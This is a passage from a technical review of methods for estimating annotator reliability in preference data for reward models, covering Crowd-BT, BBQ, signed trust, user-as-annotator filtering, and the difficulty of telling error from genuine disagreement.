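P = ησ(Δ) + (1 − η)σ(−Δ)

η is one minus the flip rate defined earlier. A teacher with η = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry rule. At η = 0.5 the two terms sum to one half for any gap, so the labels have no effect on the scores. At η = 0 the teacher reports the opposite preference, and the model reverses the labels.

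The extra term also limits the damage from a single slip. Suppose a teacher prefers an output that the model scores three points below the other. In the ordinary loss, the gradient with respect to the score gap has a magnitude of 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. If the teacher's η is 0.9, the magnitude is only 0.26, because the label is more likely to be a slip than a sign that the scores are wrong.

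Fitting the model can fail if every output in one group beats every output that it meets from another group. Moving the two groups further apart then always makes the labels more probable, so the scores grow without limit. Chen and colleagues prevent this by adding an imaginary output that a perfect annotator compares twice with each real output, with one win and one loss. These comparisons pull all the scores towards that of the imaginary output. A parameter λ sets their weight, and Crowd-BT beat the ordinary model in the paper's experiments for values of λ from 0.1 to 10.

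The invented comparisons don't resolve another ambiguity. Reversing every score gap and replacing every η with 1 − η leaves the probability of every label unchanged. It also leaves the penalty unchanged, because each output has one invented win and one invented loss. The starting point therefore determines which of the two opposite solutions the procedure finds. Chen and colleagues assume that most annotators do better than chance, so they recommend setting η = 1 for everyone and fitting the scores first. If there may be many bad annotators, they suggest starting from each person's record on a few comparisons with known answers. Without experts, they add, one could treat a pair's answer as known when more than ten annotators have judged it and at least 90% agree. However, an error that the annotators share would pass that test.

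There is some evidence that Crowd-BT can do worse than ignoring reliability. In *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019), Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues asked workers to compare Google's first page of search results with Yandex's fifth, a comparison Google should win. They then added simulated workers who always chose the page on the left, up to the number of real workers. The plain Bradley-Terry model still put Google ahead at every level of contamination, but Crowd-BT did not.

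In theory such workers should get an η of about 0.5 and lose their influence. But people who always choose the left side agree perfectly with each other whenever they see a pair in the same order. Crowd-BT may therefore have rated them as reliable, as in the example of the three teachers who like length. Randomizing the order of each pair separately for each teacher would break up this agreement.

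### A Bayesian version

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, replace η with a probability q that the teacher makes an informed judgement, and assume that the teacher otherwise tosses a coin:

P = qσ(Δ) + (1 − q)/2

BBQ uses the same formula as Crowd-BT with q = 2η − 1, except that q cannot be negative. It can therefore ignore a teacher's answers but not reverse them.

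BBQ's advantage is that it is fitted with a form of EM, which has no step size to tune, though it can still stop at a local optimum. For each label, BBQ computes the probability that the teacher was judging rather than guessing. If q is 0.8 and the current scores give the teacher's choice a probability of 0.9, this is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.1), or 0.88. If they give the choice a probability of 0.1, it is 0.44. The teacher's new q is the average of these values over all of that teacher's labels, so nine labels of the first kind and one of the second would raise q from 0.8 to about 0.83. A prior, which works like a few extra labels for each teacher, keeps q from becoming extreme when a teacher has given few labels. BBQ updates the scores with a similar formula.

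Aczel and colleagues tested how stable the results were by repeatedly drawing random groups of raters from the same study. The table gives the share of these groups in which each method identified the correct best item, for the data with an outside reference ranking. HUMAINE compares language models, and the other three columns come from one study of 28 image-compression models.

| Method | HUMAINE | Images, all raters | Images, screened raters | Images, unscreened raters |
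|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all raters equal | 97.4% | 75.3% | 98.9% | 23.6% |
| Crowd-BT | 82.7% | 85.5% | 97.2% | 32.4% |
| BBQ | 98.5% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 61.4% |

BBQ's gains are large when raters vary in reliability. But the same table shows that a simpler method, using only raters who passed routine checks of their eyesight and display, raised the ordinary model's score from 75.3% to 98.9%, nearly as much as modelling reliability did.

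Naming the single best item is also a narrow test. Agreement with the whole reference ranking matters more for a reward model, and on that measure BBQ and the ordinary model were never more than 0.023 apart, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper states that BBQ came first or second on this measure in every dataset, but in its reported results for the screened raters, BBQ came last of the three by a tiny margin.

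Crowd-BT may have performed poorly partly because of the software. Aczel and colleagues used an implementation from Google Research, whose rater model they describe as a simplified version of the 2013 method. They also think Crowd-BT did worse because most raters in the image study had made fewer than 40 comparisons. The paper discloses a conflict of interest, since two of the three researchers worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of evaluation and paid for the image study.

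### What can be learned about β

In both models so far, a careless teacher errs as often on easy pairs as on hard ones, apart from the noise that all teachers share. The alternative is to give each teacher their own β. As with a single teacher, the labels determine only the product βΔ. If a teacher picks the better output of a pair 90% of the time, βΔ is the log-odds of 0.9, or 2.20.

A second teacher who judges the same pair makes a comparison possible. If that teacher picks the better output 70% of the time, the product is 0.85. The gap is the same for both teachers, so it cancels:

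β₁/β₂ = log(0.9/0.1) / log(0.7/0.3) = 2.20/0.85 = 2.6

Freedman and colleagues build on this relation in their Theorem 6.1 to estimate β from observed choices. The theorem assumes that the teachers share one utility function. The ratio is also fairly uncertain with realistic amounts of data. If each teacher had answered the question 100 times, the standard error of the ratio would be about 0.8.

We can use the ratio to predict how often the two teachers will be right on other pairs. On easy pairs, where the better teacher is right 99% of the time, the weaker one should be right 85% of the time. Crowd-BT, fitted to the same 90% and 70% with η = 1 for the better teacher, gives the weaker one an η of 0.75 and predicts only 75%. Easy pairs are therefore the ones to use for finding out which of the two models describes a group of teachers.

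Freedman and colleagues simulated the estimation with two teachers whose true β values were 0.01 and 1.0. Over 100 runs of 1,000 steps, the mean squared error was 0.061. Its square root, about 0.25, is a quarter of the better teacher's β but 25 times the weaker teacher's. An estimate of zero for the weaker teacher would have been off by only 0.01.

An error of this size can matter. In the paper's example of recommending research papers, the most relevant type of paper is worth 8 and the least relevant is worth 1. With this gap of 7, a teacher with β = 0.25 picks the better type 85% of the time, and a teacher with β = 0.01 picks it 52%. If 0.061 is the average error over both teachers, the error for the weaker one could be smaller, but we can't tell from the average alone.

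The estimates are good enough to rank these two teachers, because their true β values are about four typical errors apart, but not to distinguish a teacher with β = 0.01 from one with β = 0.2. No method could estimate the weaker teacher's β precisely from so few labels, because that teacher is right 50.25% of the time on pairs with a gap of 1, and distinguishing this from guessing would take about 150,000 labels.

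### Fixing the scale

The developer has to choose a value for one quantity to turn ratios into absolute numbers. Freedman and colleagues assume that the utilities run between known limits, which fixes the largest gap and therefore β. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests setting the teachers' average β, which it calls precision, to 1. It offers centring the scores on zero as an alternative, but that doesn't fix the scale, because it only rules out adding a constant to every score.

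The choice of convention changes the size of every reward but not which of two outputs scores higher. It therefore shifts the balance between the reward and the penalty that keeps a language model near its starting point, so a developer who changes the convention should adjust that penalty as well.

Xie and colleagues fit the model by alternating small updates to the scores and the precisions, starting with every precision at 1. They also prove that when teachers differ in precision, estimating each teacher's precision gives less variable estimates of the scores than treating all teachers alike. The proof assumes unlimited data, independent labels and the correct formula for the teachers' choices. Estimating the precisions uses up some of the information in the labels, and their variance formula includes a term for this loss. With few labels per teacher, the loss could exceed the benefit.

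*Finding the Signal in the Spam* uses the same β model and fits it with a form of EM. It adds an unobserved variable for each label, and given that variable, the logistic formula becomes a bell curve. The products of each teacher's β and each item's reward form a rank-one table, like the table of covariances in the spectral method, and each label is a noisy measurement of the difference between two entries in one row. This lets the researchers prove that their algorithm converges. They report that it is highly robust to spammers and adversarial workers.

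*Relatively Rational*, a 2024 workshop paper, accepts the indeterminacy and estimates only the ratios between teachers' rationalities, along with their shared utilities. According to *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026), the method in *Relatively Rational* works with comparisons of single actions and does not train a neural reward model.

### When no two teachers share a pair

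Hosseini and colleagues prove the conditions under which the scores and every teacher's β can be recovered, up to a common scale, a sign and an added constant. A chain of comparisons must connect all the outputs, and a chain of shared pairs must connect all the teachers. The two outputs in each of these shared pairs must differ in reward. The result treats each output's score as a separate unknown, so it doesn't cover datasets in which every pair has a single label.

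The structure of a reward model can make it possible to compare the reliability of two teachers who judge entirely different pairs. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of accuracy and tone. Fitted separately, the first teacher's labels give weights of 2 for accuracy and 1 for tone, and the second teacher's give 1 and 0.5. One reward function fits both if the first teacher's β is twice the second's. If the second teacher's weights were instead 1 and 2, no choice of β would let one reward function fit both, which would mean that the two want different things or that one of them is less reliable on one of the qualities. If the first teacher saw only pairs that differ in accuracy and the second only pairs that differ in tone, the labels could not determine the ratio of their β values.

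A neural network learns its own features, so nobody can check in advance that two teachers' pairs vary in the same ones. In the main experiments of Hosseini and colleagues, no two teachers label the same pair. The researchers describe the shared network as helping training, not as guaranteeing a unique answer.

### Reversing a teacher's labels

Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, lets β become negative. It takes a teacher's labels as given when this trust value is positive, gives them little influence when it is near zero, and reverses them when it is negative. Trust rises during training when a teacher's labels agree with the current scores and falls when they contradict them. The method divides every trust value by the largest absolute value, so the most trusted or most distrusted teacher always has a value of 1 or −1. It also weights each teacher's loss by the absolute value of the trust, so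 a guesser's influence on the scores falls with the square of the trust value, faster than it would without this weighting.

Because trust can be negative, the method has the same two opposite solutions as Crowd-BT. The researchers tested which one it finds, using four simulated teachers who each gave 256 labels. They started the reward model either with large random scores or with all scores at zero. The table gives the share of 200 runs that found the correct solution, meaning that the learned reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true reward.

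| Teachers | Large random start | Start at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 62.5% | 0% |

When training starts at zero, every teacher counts equally in the first step, so the majority sets its direction. In a larger test with ten teachers, training from zero reached the right solution in about 99% of runs when reliable teachers outnumbered reversed ones, but it learned the opposite reward when reversed teachers were in the majority.

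With a random start, the reward model's scores favor some answers before training on any labels, and the method trusts teachers who happen to agree with those scores. The researchers give this explanation, but alone it would predict success about half the time, not 18%. Random scores probably also cause failures by making every teacher look like a guesser, which pushes all the trust values down towards zero. Since these values start at only 0.01, a single step can make them negative, and the method then reverses every teacher's labels. A smaller random start avoided most of these failures. When the score gaps were about 0.5 or less, every mixture with a reliable majority succeeded at least 92% of the time.

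The researchers then trained simulated robots with three reliable teachers and one who gave reversed answers. On a task of sweeping an object into a hole, the method succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, a standard algorithm that treats all teachers as equally reliable, almost never succeeded, and RIME, which filters out suspicious labels one by one, succeeded about half as often as the new method. On a running task, the new method scored about 800 and the alternatives at most 570. The differences between methods were smaller when the fourth teacher guessed instead of reversing the answers.

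A consistently reversed teacher can be more useful than a guesser. In a walking task with two reliable teachers, two guessers and one reversed teacher, the robot scored 533 after 500 comparisons. When a third guesser replaced the reversed teacher, the robot scored 263. The difference had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

The researchers also put Crowd-BT's formula into the same reward network. It scored about 850 on the walking task, against 950 for signed trust, and became unstable late in training. But the simulated teachers all followed the Boltzmann rule that signed trust assumes, with a β of 1, 0 or −1. Teachers with a constant flip rate would have given Crowd-BT a fairer test.

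It is unclear how often real teachers answer backwards, though some could do so by misreading the instructions. Aczel and colleagues found unscreened raters who agreed with the final ranking less than half the time, but about one in eight pure guessers would agree 40% of the time or less over 40 labels. Reversing a guesser's answers would add noise. The simulations are reassuring about teachers who only sometimes answer backwards. When a teacher reversed answers at random half the time, the learned trust stayed near zero or slightly positive.

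### Users who judge their own conversations

A chatbot company can collect labels from its users by showing them two replies and asking which they prefer. It can't plant test questions in their conversations, and no two users ask the same thing. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose drawing the two replies from different models, one known to be stronger. Attentive users should then choose the stronger model's reply more often than users who click at random.

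Let μ be the share of comparisons in which people in general prefer the stronger model's reply, and let η run from 0 for a user who guesses to 1 for a fully attentive user. (This η corresponds to q in BBQ.) The chance that the user picks the stronger model is

½ + η(μ − ½)

An EM algorithm estimates the distribution of attentiveness among users, then each user's attentiveness. The company trains only on labels from users whose estimated attentiveness is above a chosen threshold. Cai and Li prove that the estimates approach the true values as the numbers of users and of labels per user grow, and they report that the filtered data improved the alignment of language models.

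The scale problem also occurs here, in a different form. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive (η = 1) with μ = 0.6, or have η = 0.2 with μ = 1. Cai and Li's main analysis therefore assumes that μ is known and the same for all users. They suggest that engineers or language experts could estimate μ from a few tens of comparisons.

Fifty comparisons are probably too few when the models are close. If the true μ is 0.6, the standard error is seven percentage points, so an estimate of 0.67 would not be unusual. With that estimate, a fully attentive user would appear to have an η of 0.6. The error affects every user equally, so their ranking doesn't change, but a fixed threshold would exclude the wrong number of people.

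The assumption that μ is the same for everyone is harder to defend, because users choose their own topics. If both models write poetry equally well, a careful user who asks only for poems will seem to be guessing. Cai and Li propose grouping similar users or taking the prompt into account.

The method also needs many labels from each user. Separating a fully attentive user from a guesser, with a 5% chance of error either way, takes about 270 labels when μ is 0.6, about 60 when it is 0.7 and about 13 when it is 0.9. A larger difference between the models makes users easier to assess but makes the comparisons less useful for training, since the answers are more obvious.

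A reward model could reduce the number of labels needed by predicting each pair separately. Suppose that attentive users prefer the stronger model's reply 90% of the time on five-eighths of the prompts and 10% of the time on the rest. On average they choose the stronger model 60% of the time, so Cai and Li's method needs 270 labels. With a reward model that correctly predicted the rate for each prompt, about 13 would be enough. But that reward model learned from the same users, so the loop could again reinforce a mistake. Cai and Li avoid that risk because their μ comes from outside the loop.

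### Reliability that depends on the topic or the pair

All of these methods give each teacher a single number for reliability. Daniels-Koch and Freedman's simulated specialists show why that may not be enough. A natural extension is to let β depend on the pair of responses being compared. But if β could take any value for any pair, the reward model could learn almost any size for the gap in reward between the two responses, because β could always change to compensate.

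The developer therefore has to restrict how reliability varies. One option is to fit a separate β for each teacher on each topic. The labels then show how much more reliable one teacher is than another within each topic, but not how the scale of medical rewards relates to the scale of writing rewards. Relating the two scales requires a further assumption, such as that one particular teacher is equally reliable on both topics.

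Bugakova and colleagues use a narrower restriction. In their model, factorBT, a teacher either follows the Bradley-Terry rule or reacts to features that shouldn't matter, such as the side of the screen or a page's background design. The developer lists these features, and the model estimates how strongly each teacher reacts to each one. It can't detect a bias that isn't on the list. On a dataset about the reading difficulty of texts, factorBT was the only method whose accuracy held up when the researchers added simulated teachers who always chose the same side. In another simulation, with about 40 labels per teacher, its estimates correlated at 0.81 with the teachers' true tendency to judge properly, but only at about 0.5 with their reactions to particular features.

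Other work lets reliability vary with the content being judged. As Hosseini and colleagues describe it, a 2025 workshop paper, *Improving reward learning by estimating annotator expertise*, trains a neural reward model together with a β that depends on the annotator and the situation. It assumes that no annotator tends to choose the worse option, and it uses a trusted set of labels to decide which version of the model to keep. *Reliability-Aware Preference Learning for LLM Reward Models* (2025) estimates how reliable each individual judgement is and weights the training accordingly. This suits errors that most people make on the same kind of question, such as failing to notice a false claim. A single reliability estimate for each teacher would miss these errors, because all the teachers' estimates would be about the same.

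The table compares the methods. The label counts come from tests of each method, except for Cai and Li's, which is the calculation above.

| Method | Estimated for each teacher | Can reverse labels | Labels per teacher | Varies with the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd-BT | chance of reporting the true preference | yes | about 22 (reading difficulty) | no |
| BBQ | chance of judging rather than guessing | no | mostly under 40 (image study) | no |
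| TriTrust-PBRL | signed β | yes | 256 (simulated) | no |
| Cai and Li | attentiveness | no | 60 to 270 for a win rate of 70% to 60% | no |
| factorBT | chance of judging properly, and reaction to each listed feature | no | 13 to 22 | yes, with the listed features |

The number of labels needed to estimate a single β depends mostly on which pairs the teacher sees. The next table gives the number needed for a standard error of 20% of β, if the reward model's gaps are already correct.

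| Teacher picks the better output | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 2,500 |
| 73% | 127 |
| 92% | 57 |
| 99.3% | 150 |

Pairs of similar quality are nearly useless for estimating a teacher's reliability, because even a careful teacher is almost guessing on them. Very easy pairs are less useful than moderately easy ones, because teachers make too few mistakes on them to estimate an error rate.

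MultiPref's workers averaged about 180 labels each. That would be enough to estimate one β for a typical worker if the pairs were fairly easy, but splitting the labels among five topics leaves 37 per topic, too few for separate estimates. A developer could use a prior that keeps a teacher's β for each topic near that teacher's overall β unless the labels give strong evidence of a difference. With only 37 labels per topic, though, a real specialist's estimates would still look much like everyone else's.

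## Telling error from a different preference

All the methods so far score teachers against the answers they should have given. A teacher with different preferences will miss those answers as regularly as a careless teacher.

Suppose ten teachers label the same pairs of replies. Seven like short replies and three like detailed ones. The two groups prefer the same reply in half of the pairs and opposite replies in the other half. Each teacher reports their own preference 90% of the time. With ten labels per pair, Dawid and Skene's method will nearly always infer the answer that the seven prefer. Measured against those answers, the seven are right 90% of the time and the three are right 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of the time, the same as if they had guessed at random.

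| Share of pairs on which the groups disagree | Score of the seven | Score of the three |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 12.5% | 90% | 80% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 100% | 90% | 10% |

In the last row, a method that can reverse labels, such as Crowd-BT, would count the three as votes for short replies.

The scores also change what the reward model learns. If every label counts equally, 66% of the labels on the disputed pairs favour the short reply, which gives a learned gap of 0.66. If the method ignores the three, 90% of the remaining labels favour it and the gap is 2.20, the same as on pairs where everybody agrees, so you can't tell from the reward that people disagreed.

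Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated a similar case with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority vote, Dawid and Skene's method and three other methods stayed accurate about the majority's answers but became less accurate about the minority's. Part of this result is unavoidable, because a method that returns one answer per item must be wrong for one group whenever the groups disagree.

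The NUTMEG method infers a separate answer for each group and estimates each annotator's competence, the chance that the annotator gives the group's answer rather than a random one. It recovered most of the minority's answers, though fewer than the majority's. With five labels per item, about a third of the items would have no minority annotator. NUTMEG's competence estimates had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar method that assumes one answer for everyone.

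### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

NUTMEG could separate the minority from the careless because the researchers told it who belonged to which group. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in a general setting that the problem has no solution without an addition of this kind. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour p(R).

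"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) models a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. Its first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. An observer who assumes nothing about the planner therefore can't rule out any reward function, even with perfect knowledge of what the person would do in every situation.

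A teacher who always picks the longer reply may want length and choose well, may want brevity and choose as badly as possible, or may have no preference and follow a habit. Each additional label from this teacher fits all three explanations equally well.

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds only a couple of minus signs, so the opposite reward is about as simple as the true one. The sign ambiguity in Crowd-BT is a special case of this. Some useless explanations are simpler still. One is that the person perfectly pursues a reward for doing whatever they do, which requires little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic explanation would also have to specify the person's biases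 and how strong each is.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex, and give informal arguments for this. The results about simplicity also require a "reasonable" programming language, because one could invent a language in which any chosen explanation is short.

### What restores an answer

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone, and call these "normative assumptions". A developer has to add similar assumptions, and the table lists the main options.

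| Added assumption or data | What it settles | Price |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher follows the Boltzmann rule with a positive β | which output the teacher prefers | any consistent bias counts as a preference |
| Most teachers do better than chance | which of two opposite solutions is right | a minority's values count as error |
| Some comparisons have known answers | how often the teacher errs on those pairs | somebody must supply the answers, and the teacher must err at the same rate elsewhere |
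| Each group has one right answer, and group membership is known | whether a dissenter is careless or shares the group's view | an error shared by the group counts as its view |
| Real preferences are stable | whether an answer was random | stable errors pass as preferences |

Checking teachers' choices against known answers works well for facts. If a search shows that a reply gives the wrong date, a teacher who prefers that reply for its accuracy has made a mistake. For tone or length, the answer key records somebody's preference, so a teacher who disagrees with it may just have a different one.

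Armstrong and Mindermann also mention a method that learns the planner from data. It starts from Boltzmann behaviour and adjusts the planner to fit someone who errs systematically. This relaxes the Boltzmann assumption without removing it, because the planner must still start out roughly right.

### Asking the same person twice

A developer can also repeat a question to the same teacher, which needs no second person and no answer key. If the teacher gives their own usual answer with probability c each time, independently, the two answers match with probability

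s = c² + (1 − c)²

and solving for c gives c = ½(1 + √(2s − 1)). In the example of the ten teachers, c is 0.9 for everyone, so the three who like detail repeat 82% of their answers, just as the seven do. A guesser repeats 50%. The repeat test therefore distinguishes the three from guessers, although all of them score 50% against the group.

Repeats also show how much of the disagreement between two people comes from different preferences rather than error. If both have c = 0.9, they should agree on 82% of the pairs where they prefer the same reply and 18% of the pairs where they prefer different replies. Someone from the seven and someone from the three agree on 50% of pairs, which is halfway between these figures, so they must prefer different replies on half of the pairs.

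*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind, on a task where nobody but the participant could supply the right answer. Participants compared two replies to their own past ChatGPT queries, one of which used personal information they had provided. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. The last column applies the formula to the study's results.

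| First answer | Same side on repeat | Rate | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 71% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 85% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 80% |

The implied values are rough. Participants could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer counted as a change, which lowers the rates. But the formula treats all pairs as equally hard, and if they differ, the average c is lower than the table shows. The sample is also small. Even if all 75 repeats were independent, the overall rate would have a standard error of about five points, and the 15-point difference between strong and slight preferences would be only about 1.4 times its standard error. The Boltzmann rule does predict a difference in that direction, however, and the researchers trained and tested their reward model on only the "much better" choices.

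That model predicted 72.8% of these choices, close to the rate at which people repeated their own choices. The ceiling is about 85%, which a model would reach by always predicting each person's usual choice.

Low consistency doesn't prove carelessness either, since careful teachers also change sides on close pairs.

### What repetition cannot detect

A teacher who always picks the longer reply gives the same answer every time a comparison is repeated, and so would rank above the careful teachers with c = 0.9 on consistency. Paying teachers for consistency would encourage rules like this. Swapping the positions of the two replies on the repeat exposes a teacher who always picks the reply on the left, but it doesn't expose a preference for length.

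Teachers can also misread the instructions consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, with each applying their own meaning perfectly consistently. The paper's suggested remedies are to interview teachers about what they think the criteria mean, or to analyse whether particular items work differently in different groups. Clearer instructions should help if teachers disagree only about the word, but if they understand it the same way and still disagree, they probably have different values.

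### Whether the answers are preferences at all

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers have spent years combining human judgements without checking whether those judgements express preferences. They draw on sixty years of research, including surveys in which people answered questions they had no opinion on. They divide responses into four types.

| Type | What happens | Strength of signal | Suggested handling |
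|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | the person has no preference but answers anyway | none | exclude it or reduce its weight |
| Constructed preference | the person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | weak | improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | the person misunderstands the task or doesn't read properly | none | fix the task or screen teachers |
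| Genuine preference | the person has a real view, which may still be unsettled | strongest | train on it and preserve differences between people |

Four proposed diagnostics check whether a person's answers stay the same when a question is asked at another time, in other words or in another order, and whether the person takes a coherent position on different questions about the same value. A developer could combine the results into a reliability score for each teacher and use it to weight that teacher's labels in the reward model's loss.

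Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these ideas to two existing datasets, looking for cases where one person had rated near-identical content at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, people rated chatbot replies during conversations. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100, and deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts.

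One analysis of PRISM found 44 cases in which a person gave different ratings to the same reply, with the prompt and model also identical. It classified 57% as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as artefacts and 2% as genuine but unsettled preferences. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced once and evasive the other time.

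The percentages depend on the researchers' judgement. They classified cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so they unsurprisingly labelled all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. The share of PRISM ratings that are inconsistent is also unclear. At the same similarity threshold, the main text gives 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 similar ones (20%), while an appendix gives 24,138 out of 43,933 (55%).

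PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so the researchers compared similar prompts. A single researcher judged three pairs to be equivalent in meaning, and on these, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. But the average ratings of the two versions were 80 and 65, so raters as a group may have seen a real difference.

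### Is a changed label a more correct one?

The paper's most striking claim is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points on the 100-point scale. Its measure of inconsistency here uses no repeated or reworded questions. Language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy. For each person and theme, the inconsistency ratio is

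(variance of the person's ratings within the theme) / (average variance in random sets of the same size from all of that person's ratings)

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers split people at the median ratio, and the more consistent half gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than the other half's. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by half that difference, about 6.6 points.

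To count flipped labels, the researchers simulated panels of five people and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half changed the labels of 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels from the less consistent half changed 11. The published figure of 18.6% probably includes both counts, which add up to 18.7%. If so, keeping only the consistent half changes about one label in nine. The paper doesn't report how many labels would flip after dropping a random half, and that number might not be small because the prompts were chosen to be borderline.

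A rater can also have a high inconsistency ratio because they are lenient, even if their standard is stable. Suppose two raters score ten prompts on one harmful theme, which differ in severity, and ten harmless prompts on other themes. The strict rater gives 100 to the nine most severe prompts, the lenient rater gives 100 to the five most severe, and both give 0 to everything else. Both apply a fixed rule without error, but the strict rater's ratio for the theme is about 0.4 and the lenient rater's is about 1.4. This could explain at least part of the strong negative correlation (−0.65) that Ghafouri and colleagues found between a person's inconsistency and their average harm rating. They interpret it as a sign that unstable judgements are biased towards permissiveness.

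The changed labels therefore show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the new labels are more correct. They are most likely stricter, so a system trained on them might refuse more requests. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful the prompts are, or on whose standard the developer means to follow. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering makes a reward model better. Researchers could learn more by showing raters their own conflicting ratings side by side and asking which they stand by.

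### Keeping disagreement or filtering it out

The first reason to keep disagreement is evidence that much of it is not noise. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a study of language inference in which disagreement persisted however many ratings the researchers collected. If people were only making random mistakes, more ratings should have revealed a clear majority on most items. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) checked minority labels in two datasets and found that most were valid opinions. Its test was lenient, though, because it counted a label as valid if somebody could explain and justify it, and people can often do that for a mistake too.

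A reward model trained on single choices loses information about how many people prefer each reply. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three people to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each reply in 150 pairs. A widely used reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer, but at only 0.57 on prompts with several.

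They then asked a language model for ten simulated votes on each training pair and trained a new reward model with the loss

−log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(w) − r(l) − m))) ]

where m is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The margin m pushes the scores further apart on pairs where the simulated voters agree. It raised the correlation on prompts with several correct answers from 0.57 to 0.63 and left the other almost unchanged. With 106 such prompts the gain is not very certain, and real votes might work better than simulated ones.

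Other methods keep the teachers separate. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) trained models to predict each annotator's label and combined the labels only at the end, which matched or beat the baselines on seven subjective tasks. Fleisig and colleagues (2023), as described by Ivey and colleagues, train on every combination of annotator and item. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how often they agree, which avoids asking about their backgrounds. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead proposed distributional reward models, which represent a spread of possible scores for each output. Ghafouri and colleagues cite both that work and Zhang and colleagues for the point that a single score hides whether people disagreed.

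The argument for filtering is that all of these models also learn from careless labels. Suppose everyone prefers the same reply, but 30% of teachers guess and the rest report their preference 90% of the time. The better reply gets 78% of the labels. It would get the same share if all teachers reported their preference 90% of the time and 15% of them truly preferred the other reply. A model of disagreement would then represent a minority that doesn't exist, and a personalised model would treat random answers as personal preferences. NUTMEG makes a mild form of this error. When the simulated groups rarely disagreed, it overestimated how often they did, and random answers made the error worse.

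The two approaches are compatible if the developer filters by something other than agreement with the majority. Repeated items can identify the guessers in this example, because guessers match their own earlier answers half the time, while members of a real minority with c = 0.9 would do so 82% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each teacher's items, and at least 15 to 20 items per teacher. With 20 repeats and a pass mark of 14 matches, about 6% of guessers would pass and about 5% of teachers with c = 0.9 would fail. This is precise enough to remove guessers but not to make finer distinctions. In MultiPref, even repeating 8% of items would give only about 14 repeats per worker on average.

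Written principles can help distinguish error from preference in individual pairs. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) study how teachers weigh principles against each other. When someone asks about feeling tired, for example, accuracy and reducing the person's anxiety may favour different replies, and the teacher's choice shows which principle they rank higher. If every relevant principle favours one reply and the teacher picks the other, an error is more likely. Buyl and colleagues conclude that annotators in two safety datasets often used their discretion arbitrarily. That conclusion could be unfair to teachers who care about something missing from the list of principles.

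### Who a reliability score excludes

If a social group's preferences differ from the majority's, a score based on agreement will measure membership of that group as well as skill. In the example of the ten teachers, a pass mark just above 80% would exclude all three who like detail if they disagreed with the seven on only one pair in eight. The same could happen to people with less education or people from a culture with different ideas of politeness. When senior researchers provide the answer key, a teacher's score partly measures how similar the teacher is to them.

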